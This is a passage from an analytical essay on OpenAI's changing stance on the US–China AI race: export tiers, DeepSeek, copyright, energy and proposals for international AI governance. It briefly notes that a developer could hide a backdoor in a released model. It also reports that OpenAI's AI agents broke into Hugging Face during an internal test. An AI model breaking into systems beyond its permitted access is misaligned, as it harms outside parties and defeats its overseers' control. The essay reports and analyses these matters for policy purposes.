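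The lead may also be short-lived. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, because rivals quickly copy what the leader knows. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reported that the most used model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month in 2025. It also reported that the latest Chinese models were within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

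These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. Altman said in an October 2026 interview with Politico that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). So the United States may have a real lead, but it is much less clear whether it can turn that lead into lasting control over how other countries use AI.

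Altman's comparison with electricity doesn't support his argument here. The countries that electrified first gained a great deal, but they did not get to decide how everyone else would live. If AI is similar, coming second is a serious disadvantage but far from the end of democracy. If AI is closer to a decisive weapon, the choice is starker, but the dangers he left out of the op-ed become relevant again.

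Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three risks of an AI race: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control to the systems they are racing to build. Losing control would be a third outcome, and a terrible one, in which neither democracies nor dictatorships decide the future.

In June 2024, a month before the op-ed, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing while taking loss of control seriously. He reasoned that if the United States is well ahead, it can use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment and still finish first. Altman could have used this argument to connect his two positions, but he didn't. Rendall and colleagues reply that it assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that an American government would choose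 to use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

The misuses Altman listed also depend on a lead in AI to very different degrees. A lead matters for cyberweapons because the attacker's AI has to beat the defender's. It matters much less for domestic surveillance, since a government can watch its own citizens with the second-best AI, and an American lead would not prevent this. China can already pressure companies that operate on its territory to share user data. A lead would extend that power if foreign companies came to depend on Chinese systems. This is plausible, but Altman did not explain how it would happen.

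Altman's prediction that authoritarian countries would hoard the benefits looks poor so far. By August 2026, virtually all the major Chinese AI companies were releasing models that anyone could download, while OpenAI's most powerful models were still closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, some American officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models, as Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reported. However, Altman's prediction was about what would happen if China led, and companies that are behind have good commercial reasons to give their models away. Beijing might well stop the releases later, though nobody has seen it do so yet.

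### What "democratic" and "authoritarian" meant

In the 2023 proposal, OpenAI's leaders used "democratically" to mean that the whole world would make decisions about AI, and people in China would have had as much say as people in the United States.

By July 2024, Altman was using "democratic" to describe the countries that build AI. He wrote that "democratic AI" was ahead because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate. In this sense, a model counts as democratic because of where its makers work, even if a handful of executives decide how it behaves. Unlike people in China, American voters can elect legislators who might regulate ChatGPT, but that is far from the worldwide decision OpenAI had said it wanted. The newer sense had a precedent in Altman's 2023 Senate remarks, which mentioned "democratic values". In 2025, OpenAI set it out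 as three "democratic principles".

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the concern in Washington in 2021 and 2022 was that anyone might misuse advanced AI. It then narrowed to China as the authoritarian state that might develop it first. Altman's phrase "regimes and movements" could include others, but he named only Russia and China.

In July 2026 he widened the term "authoritarianism" again to cover the concentration of AI in any one company or state. Politis reported that he feared a single company could end up in control. In the October interview he said that AI could go wrong if people lost control of it or if somebody gathered too much power in the name of safety. Huxiu's account makes clear that he was thinking of Anthropic, and he called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the benefits.

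OpenAI's official language moved in the same direction. Its 2026 principles commit it to resisting concentrated control of AI, including control by OpenAI itself, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. In *Introducing AI Futures*, OpenAI's Strategic Futures team called concentration of power the largest and most serious category of long-run risk.

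"Democratic" also recovered some of its 2023 meaning, which was about who decides. Altman, quoted by The Rundown AI, wrote in the Financial Times in 2026 that laboratories develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Elected representatives answer to national electorates, though, so the people around the world who were supposed to decide in the 2023 version have a say only if they live in a democracy, and mostly over companies in their own country.

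The broader meaning of "authoritarian" weakens the 2024 argument. If one American company can be an authoritarian danger, an American lead does not guarantee a democratic future, which also depends on how the United States divides power over AI at home. Altman seems to accept part of this. He told Politico that he wanted the United States to lead but did not want only Americans to benefit.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

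Researchers had been warning about this kind of language for years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of an actual AI race separately from the risks of describing AI development as a race. Either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

The language can start a race even if nobody is racing to begin with. American officials hear that China is about to overtake them, so they treat safety rules as a handicap and start to keep their work secret. Chinese officials see the secrecy and the missing rules, conclude that the Americans are seeking a decisive advantage, and do the same. The Americans then take this response as proof that they were right. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of releasing its systems.

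Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, later went further and called the race narrative a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a contest for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West. He thought the real race to artificial general intelligence was between companies based mostly in the United States.

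Altman did not invent the competition, since China had announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 seven years before his op-ed. American fears of losing a race began with that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a paper dated November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already cited ambitions like China's as a real shift in strategy.

He exaggerated it early on, though. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that he told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

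The reply is also weaker than it seems, because China's plan shows that it wants a leading AI industry, which a country can want without rushing to build superintelligence. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would probably have to do. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Altman did in the op-ed.

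The Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so it is not independent support for his view. It acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence. Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues write only that China is not obviously trying to win a race to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They add that it might feel compelled to join one if the American story takes hold.

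There is a little evidence that the story already has effects in China. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect one would expect from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument.

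Altman could have asked for most of the same policies without taking this risk. The United States can guard its model weights, build power stations and clarify its export rules without announcing that the only alternative to its leadership is authoritarian rule.

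## OpenAI's 2025 requests to Washington

In 2025 OpenAI asked the US government for relief from state laws, larger export markets, favourable copyright rules, help with data centres and faster government contracts. It gave competition with China as a reason for each request. The company set out its argument in a January policy paper and made most of the requests in a March filing to the White House. It returned to them in Senate testimony in May and an October letter about electricity.

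### The Economic Blueprint

OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration. In the foreword, Lehane wrote that AI was too powerful to let autocrats lead and shape it. In a Fox News Digital report reposted by RICentral, he said that the United States was building democratic AI while China would build the autocratic kind, and called this "really like a zero-sum race". In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's head of information security as calling AI "the ultimate race".

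OpenAI listed three principles of democratic AI, which it described as values the United States had always stood for:

- A free market with fair competition.
- Freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, if they follow common-sense safety standards and answer for it when they don't.
- Preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

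None of these involves voting, and a government could adopt the first two without holding an election. The third does exclude China's use of AI for surveillance, but it applies only to governments, so a company could amass the same power without breaking it.

OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and warned that any money the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. The only source it linked on that page was its own infrastructure paper. The warning also ignores other options. An investor who finds no good American project can build in France or the Gulf, or buy something else, and US Treasury rules had restricted American investment in Chinese AI since 2 January. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counted the warning among the document's more provocative claims. It also objected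 to OpenAI's comparison of AI regulation with Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited cars to four miles an hour.

OpenAI still wanted some international work on safety, and proposed a US-led coalition to develop shared standards as an alternative to a "patchwork of state and international regulations" that might hold American companies back. Two months later, it left the proposal out of its filing to the White House.

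### Relief from state laws

In the March filing, Lehane (2025) first asked for protection from state regulation. He counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. A week earlier, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had counted 741 pending bills, according to *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025).

The number of bills makes the problem look much larger than the one Lehane's remedy would address. Most bills never become law, and these covered many subjects, including discrimination by AI systems. Lehane asked that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor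 had vetoed six months earlier. A law against biased hiring software would fall outside that exemption. Lehane also acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

Lehane argued that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is partly true, since California can take OpenAI to court but has little power over a foreign laboratory whose model anyone can download. But the same argument could be made against any domestic rule, including the federal licences Altman had wanted in 2023. To justify an exemption, OpenAI would need to show that a particular rule burdens American companies enough to affect who leads in AI, and Lehane didn't try to show this.

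OpenAI and the few other companies with frontier models would gain most, because they would exchange binding state rules for a "purely voluntary" programme. Lehane also suggested rewarding participants with an easier path to government contracts, which Meyer thought showed "no small degree of chutzpah".

### The export scheme

Lehane wanted the United States to use export policy both to keep chips away from China and to get as much of the world as possible to build on American technology. He called the second aim "winning diffusion".

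Lehane explained the goal with two marketing terms. A product's total addressable market is everyone who might buy it, and its serviceable addressable market is the part a seller can realistically reach. He defined the total market for American AI as the whole world except China and "its few allies", and the serviceable market as the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails". He wanted Washington to get as many of those countries as possible to commit.

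Lehane gave no figures for either market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May that 18% of the world's people live in China, 4% in the United States and 78% elsewhere. By population, Lehane's total market is therefore at most 82% of the world, and the competition is over the 78% who live in neither country. OpenAI lost little by giving up the Chinese market, because it didn't offer ChatGPT there.

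OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers of the Biden administration's diffusion rule but changing who belonged in each:

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| I | US allies, and others that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to leak chips | No national cap on chips, with security rules for data centres |
| II | Countries with a history of letting controlled chips or American technology reach Tier III | Stricter controls, with a path to Tier I |
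| III | China, countries aligned with it and others under a US arms embargo | No access to "democratic AI systems", and possibly tighter chip controls |

OpenAI's proposal would have moved most of the countries under caps in Biden's middle tier to the top tier. Data-centre operators in Tier II countries could still have bought advanced chips if they met Tier I security standards and added further protections, such as hardware features that make the chips harder to divert.

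The tiers mix up how a country treats its citizens with how well it guards its chips. A country with good customs controls and no interest in democratic principles fits neither Tier I nor Tier II. It could probably get into Tier I with a promise, because Lehane wrote that countries could qualify by using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens" but gave no test for this. He described how a country could move up from Tier II but not how one could lose Tier I status. The bottom tier has a similar problem, because US arms embargoes also cover countries such as Somalia and the Central African Republic, which can barely be called China's partners in AI.

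Here OpenAI argued that Beijing would use the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, to coerce countries that needed tools and money into adopting Chinese AI. Smith told senators that the first supplier in a country is difficult to replace, as Huawei had shown with 5G networks. This is a good reason to sell American AI widely, but it applies equally to dictatorships that would otherwise buy from China, so it does little to support the democratic condition.

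American chipmakers, cloud companies and OpenAI itself were likely to benefit. Lehane also wanted coordinated global bans on Huawei chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that controls on exporting model weights, "if any", should leave room to promote American models.

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project called the strategy neo-mercantilist, meaning that it used trade to build up American state power, with OpenAI as a protected national champion. He pointed out that the company's first democratic principle was a free market, yet it wanted to restrict Chinese competition, and that other countries would have to follow democratic principles "set out by the US government". The inconsistency is real, and OpenAI could defend the bans only on security grounds. But Mueller gives too little weight to OpenAI's proposal to remove the caps, which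 would have made trade with most of the world freer than under Biden's rule.

### DeepSeek and the proposed bans

The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 in January, and that month its app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the US App Store (Michigan Public, 2025). In the filing, Lehane judged R1 to be at best on par with several American models. He thought it mattered because it showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

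He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but gave no evidence for either claim. He wrote that the party could force the company to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required it to hand over user data. He linked to a Cisco security assessment to support his claim that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

Mueller called the claim of state subsidies false. Futurism's *Controlled Opposition* reported that DeepSeek is privately owned and that nothing indicates party control, though the Chinese government now guards it closely for national security reasons. Lehane's claim that Beijing could put pressure on the company was better supported, since a private owner in China has little protection from the state.

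The privacy claim depends on how someone uses DeepSeek. The app sends data to China, and Smith told senators that Microsoft therefore forbids its employees to use it. But anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, in which case DeepSeek never receives the data. Microsoft had examined the model and altered it to remove what Smith called harmful side effects. By April, developers could get the model through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Stoyanovich (2025), in *DeepSeek*.

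Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the warning about manipulation, arguing that nobody in Beijing can change a model that an American company has already downloaded. That is right, but a developer could train a hidden behaviour into a model before releasing it, and buyers might not find it. This is a reason to test foreign models carefully before using them in power grids, and Lehane asked the government to check them for back doors.

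OpenAI also had a more specific complaint that Lehane left out of the filing. In January the company had said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "inappropriately distilled" its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing products. OpenAI later alleged to a House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their origin to get around its restrictions, according to a Reuters report reposted by Tech Digest.

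Some news reports made the proposed bans sound broader than they were. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* described a ban on using DeepSeek in governments, military and intelligence services. Lehane mentioned such services in a different request, which was to stop data centres in Tier I countries from working with the military and intelligence services of China and other Tier III countries.

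The ban on Chinese models appears in a list of security requirements that Washington "could" impose on data centres in Tier I countries. It would cover models "that violate user privacy and create security risks", along with Chinese equipment such as Huawei's Ascend chips. Lehane didn't ask for a ban on the app or on running DeepSeek's model at home. He warned against using it in critical infrastructure but didn't propose banning it there. But most businesses rent their computing power, so if cloud providers had to remove a Chinese model, many customers would have no practical way to use it. OpenAI would benefit, because DeepSeek was giving away a product similar to one OpenAI sold.

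### Copyright

OpenAI trains its models on books, articles and other copyrighted work, and argues that this is fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In March 2025 authors, music labels and others were contesting that claim in court. Lehane asked the government to protect fair use for AI training, intervene in lawsuits where important principles were at risk and stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies.

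His most extreme claim about China concerned copyright. He argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data regardless of the law, and that if they kept unlimited access while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Without fair use, American companies might still get the data by buying licences, as OpenAI had already done with several publishers. The disadvantage would then be the cost, perhaps a large one, which Lehane didn't estimate. Altman told senators in May that a company also needs computing power and algorithms, and the United States led China in computing power. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's legal position defensible but thought it absurd that losing some training data could decide the competition. He preferred compulsory licensing like that for music on the radio, which would let companies use the work as long as they paid its creators.

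OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it was a defendant in several of the lawsuits. Its request was also in tension with its complaint about Chinese theft. A reader quoted by Mueller found it ironic that OpenAI objected to DeepSeek training on its output while defending its own training on other people's work. The cases differ legally, because OpenAI's customers agree to its terms and most authors never agreed to anything, but that difference hardly makes OpenAI look better.

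### Data centres and government contracts

For infrastructure, Lehane repeated the Blueprint's warning about investment, although the $175 billion had become "hundreds of billions of dollars". He supported government purchase commitments, loans and tax credits for data centres. He also proposed:

- A transmission law as ambitious as the 1956 act that funded the interstate highways, because new power lines can take ten years or more.
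- Special zones with faster permits and exemptions from some environmental reviews, possibly on national security grounds.
- Use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put certain orders first, to speed up delivery of turbines and transformers.

OpenAI stood to gain directly from these requests, having announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, in January. But better transmission would also help other industries and households, so the requests had a broader public benefit than relief from state safety rules. Even Mowshowitz, who disliked most of the filing, supported faster permits. He opposed the tax incentives because he thought private companies would invest without them once the government removed the obstacles.

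The last part of the filing was about selling AI to the government. Lehane wrote that security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the commercial sector, with no clear evidence of better protection. He wanted a faster route, and his possible criteria for it included incorporation in the United States and an in-house model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. These criteria would favour OpenAI and its main American rivals over smaller software firms. He also asked the government to fund custom models trained on classified data.

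Lehane justified all this by pointing to China's targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military. He wanted the US government to set an example of using AI to keep people free. The case for faster approvals hardly depends on China, though, because a process that takes a year longer than necessary and protects nothing is worth fixing anyway.

### What the filing left out

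Lehane's main request about international standards was that Washington represent American companies' interests in the bodies that write them and encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. He did not propose an international safety agency. He also did not propose any dialogue with China, which Altman had still called for in the July 2024 op-ed.

The filing did cover some safety risks. Lehane asked for federal help in testing whether models could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He also wrote that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence, but he didn't mention the possibility of people losing control of it, which had been central to the 2023 proposal.

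### Altman's return to the Senate

On 8 May Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during Trump's term. He wanted an American-led version of AI built on democratic values to prevail "over an authoritarian one". He also promoted OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centres.

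Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted how far Altman's position had shifted since 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." In 2023, he had recommended licences for very powerful future systems, which are a form of prior approval. Cruz had worded the question to invite Altman's answer, but Altman didn't mention an exception for such systems.

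Altman was more moderate with Senator Brian Schatz, who asked whether the industry could regulate itself for now. He said no, and called some policy good, but said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes, while Altman thought it could be helpful but wasn't needed.

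He also sounded calmer about DeepSeek than Lehane had in March. Cruz asked how big a deal it was, and Altman replied, "Not a huge deal." He expected more good models from its researchers and said it would be bad if its app displaced ChatGPT and other American apps, which did not seem to be happening. But he shared Lehane's view that the American lead was small.

Altman told Cruz he was glad the administration was rescinding the diffusion rule, though eight weeks earlier OpenAI had asked to keep the rule's three tiers. His reason, that policy should aim at "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", was consistent with the filing. He wanted "the whole world on the US stack", from chips to apps. In Beijing in 2023 he had presented open-source models as part of OpenAI's safety work, but now he said the company would release one because "we want people to build on the US stack".

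Altman acknowledged that this policy overlapped with his company's interests. He argued that American companies needed to win with products that people use every day, then added, "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit", a finance expression for promoting one's own investments.

### The electricity letter

That summer Altman told reporters he was worried about China and doubted that chip controls alone would hold it back. According to Asianet Newsable, he thought China could probably outpace the United States in building capacity to run AI models. That capacity depends heavily on electricity. In its June proposals, OpenAI (2025) had already tied energy policy to competition with China and contrasted democratic AI with China's "autocratic version".

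On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about an "electron gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, more than half of the world's growth, while the United States had added 51. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The "12%" he gave for the United States is its share of what China added, though a reader could easily take it for a share of global growth. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, about double what the United States added in 2024 and ten times Stargate's entire planned capacity.

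This was OpenAI's strongest argument about China that year, because the shortage is physical and the difference is huge. Smith had also warned senators never to underestimate how fast China can build power plants. But new capacity is only a rough measure of an advantage in AI. China has four times as many people as the United States and far more heavy industry, so most of its new electricity will go to uses other than AI. Much of the new capacity is also solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. This is also true in the United States, where senators at the May hearing said renewables and batteries made up 90% or more of new capacity.

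Lehane asked Washington to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI servers and data centres and to offer grants and loan guarantees to makers of scarce equipment. He wanted a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials and proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for military and intelligence work. These measures would lower OpenAI's costs or bring it business, though manufacturers and electricians would gain too.

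He repeated the request for relief from state laws, this time for companies that worked voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. He also wanted the centre to "guard against burdensome international regulations", which was very different from the 2023 proposal.

### Was OpenAI only answering the question?

The best defence of the March filing is that OpenAI gave the government what it asked for. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) called for ideas for a plan to secure American dominance. The formal notice, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), also asked how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. A proposal for talks with Beijing would have been a strange answer, and officials would probably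 have ignored it. Mowshowitz also criticised Anthropic's reply to the same request for neglecting existential risk, which suggests that the request influenced what companies chose to leave out.

He didn't think this excused OpenAI. He thought the company had chosen jingoistic language to please the administration and investors, and that readers should hold the company to what it had written.

The defence explains the filing's emphasis better than it explains where the argument came from. The government published its request on 6 February, more than three weeks after the Blueprint, in which OpenAI called AI a race that America "can and must win". When OpenAI (2025) announced the March filing, it said that the proposals came from the Blueprint, except those on copyright, which updated the Blueprint. Trump had already won the election when the Blueprint appeared, so OpenAI may well have written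 it with his administration in mind, but it chose the argument about China before his officials published their request.

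## The case for a US-led body that includes China

In 2026 OpenAI's leaders combined their two earlier positions. They still wanted the United States to lead in AI, but now wanted it to use that lead to set up an international body that China could join. Altman had hinted at this in the last of his four demands in 2024, when he asked for global norms and a dialogue with Beijing.

The argument depends on timing, because a country that is ahead has technology that others want and can offer access in return for following common rules. That offer is worth less if its rivals catch up. Leaving China out would also bring back the problem that the 2023 proposal was meant to solve, since careful American companies could still fall behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's leaders developed the position over ten months in speeches, interviews and company posts, and not all of its parts are consistent with each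 other.

### From New Delhi to the G7

In New Delhi on 19 February, Altman said that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He thought that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. In his closing remarks, he said the world might need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, and that it should be able to respond quickly when circumstances change.

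The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme to approve the Additional Protocol, and on Altman's timetable superintelligence could arrive in less time. He didn't explain how a body of many governments would move faster, or who would lead it. He named neither the United States nor China, though he warned that centralising AI in "one company or country could lead to ruin".

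Lehane was more specific on 13 May, a few hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing. When reporters in Washington asked him about the summit, he said the United States could use its lead to build a global governance body, with countries "including China" potentially taking part. Bloomberg Government reported that he thought AI went beyond the usual trade disputes. He suggested starting with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and connecting it to the safety institutes that other countries were creating. OpenAI had already raised that idea in Washington.

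Lehane was answering a question, and he hedged with "potentially." His answer was still a large change from March 2025, when he signed the filing that put China in the bottom tier of countries, with no access to "democratic AI systems."

OpenAI's written policy was more cautious at first. In its 3 June agenda, OpenAI supported a leading US role in setting international standards, but listed international governance bodies among the "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin considering. Five days later, Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI projects. They wanted it to allow coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up. They thought an organisation was needed because any one developer would find it hard to escape commercial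 and national competition.

In the same post, they listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. They expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. So they were asking the world for a way to slow AI development while working on the technology most likely to make slowing it necessary. They defended this by arguing that alignment is a hard research problem that human researchers will need AI's help to solve. That may be true, but the same automated researcher can also make models more capable, and they gave no rule in the post for dividing its time between the two.

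Altman took the idea to the G7 summit in France on 17 June, where leaders also met executives from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The participants discussed common standards for advanced models, and SiliconANGLE reported that the idea of an international forum came from Altman.

China is not in the G7. If those seven governments write the first standards, China will have to decide later whether to accept rules it had no part in drafting. This has happened before in banking. Central bankers from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974 and wrote its main standards among themselves, and China joined in 2009. But that took 35 years, and Altman was talking about superintelligence within a few years.

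### How the forum would work

Altman set out his plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. According to SiliconANGLE, it would have three jobs:

- Setting accepted safety standards.
- Providing expert, impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.
- Making the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules.

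He thought the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. His models were the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The aviation and financial models are closer to what he had in mind, since neither depends on a world authority that can give orders to companies.

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards and each country puts them into its own law. The US Federal Aviation Administration then checks whether other countries' regulators meet those standards. If a country fails, its airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. In banking, the Basel Committee has no legal power over any bank. Its members agree on minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold, and then write them into national rules.

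An AI forum could work in much the same way. It would publish a standard, and national institutes would test whether developers in their countries met it. Only governments that enforced the standard would get access to the best American systems. This is an attractive bargain for countries with no leading AI developer, because they would give up little and get a lot.

China would have much less to gain. It builds its own models, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there anyway. Chinese developers' biggest shortage is of advanced chips. If "the technology" in Altman's plan includes chips, Washington would have to relax its export controls on China, which OpenAI had suggested tightening a year earlier. If it covers only finished models, Beijing would be accepting limits on its own companies in return for products it can largely replace.

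American companies don't fully control the reward either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw both for a time. OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. These cases show that Washington can withhold access, as the plan requires, but also that a country could follow every rule and still lose access because American officials changed their minds. For members to rely on a forum's promises, the forum would have to limit that power, and the US government would have to agree to the limit.

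The forum would also have the 2023 agency's difficulty in inspecting software. The comparison with aviation fails here because a regulator can turn away an airline, which has to land its planes somewhere, but nobody can keep out an openly released model in the same way.

Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the companies' offer of help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Amodei also preferred something stricter, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration itself, which can ground aircraft.

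### A one-page deal with Xi

In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described new safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard and then a US-led global framework. On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements for the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. He wrote that the United States had to establish credible standards at home if it wanted to lead abroad. He also wanted governments to agree on ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

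This order makes sense because American negotiators would have trouble persuading Beijing to impose tests on Chinese companies if American companies could skip them. But the order also made the international plan depend on Congress, which had not passed such a law.

Two days later, Altman suggested a shortcut. He told Fortune that Trump and Xi would win the Nobel Peace Prize together if they agreed that neither country should take more than a certain level of risk in developing AI. He thought the agreement could fit on one page (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). It would set testing and monitoring rules that developers must meet "before anyone proceeds" and give oversight to both countries or an international body.

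The interviewer asked whether it would be enough to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, so each generation can speed up the next. Altman thought this ban alone would probably not be enough.

This statement departs further from the 2024 op-ed than any of his others in 2026. He said each country feared that the other would get superintelligence first. He wanted the agreement to prevent both a loss of control and "one country running away" with power. In 2024 he had wanted the United States to pull ahead and stay ahead. A deal that keeps either country from running away would have to limit the American lead too, at least at the most dangerous stage.

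The principle that neither side should gamble with human control fits on a page, but the rules for checking compliance would need far more space. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, has a fairly short main text and a protocol of well over a hundred pages, much of it on definitions, counting rules and inspections. Missiles are also easier to count than experiments on a computer. A one-page agreement would be worth having as a political commitment, and officials could negotiate the checks afterwards, but until they did, neither government would know whether the other was keeping its word.

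### The September standards

OpenAI published a more detailed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, but it was much weaker than the deal Altman had described ten days before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, quoted the company's assurance that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether and how to write them into law.

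CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process on the American side. They would work with existing safety institutes in ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. OpenAI wanted them to consult developers of both open and closed models and to avoid favouring any company, country or business model. It named three areas for the standards to cover:

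- How to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company.
- How people should supervise automated research, including which processes should trigger an immediate human review.
- How to classify, track and report incidents, using common levels of severity.

China was not among the ten countries. Chinese research institutions launched a rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025, so China could join a network like this without building anything new. Lehane had talked about Chinese membership in May, but OpenAI's starting group consisted of countries the United States already works with.

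OpenAI also left the decision to stop development out of the plan. On 9 September Lehane had wanted international agreement on when development should slow or stop, and on 11 September Altman had wanted rules that anyone would have to meet before going ahead. Under the plan's three areas, governments would learn how fast AI research was becoming automated and what had gone wrong, but no one would have to act on the information.

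A fair reply is that measurement has to come first, because two governments can't agree to pause at a certain level of automated research without a common way to measure it. Voluntary standards are also easier to start, since nobody has to ratify a treaty. Starting this way is sensible, but it would be an adequate response to the danger only if a binding stage followed soon.

The incident-reporting part is the most practical. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI called this a preview of the risks, though it said recursive self-improvement had not directly caused it. An agent could do the same to a company in another country, whose government would then have to work out whether it was an accident or an attack. A common reporting system would help with that even if governments never agreed on a limit.

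### Altman at the Security Council

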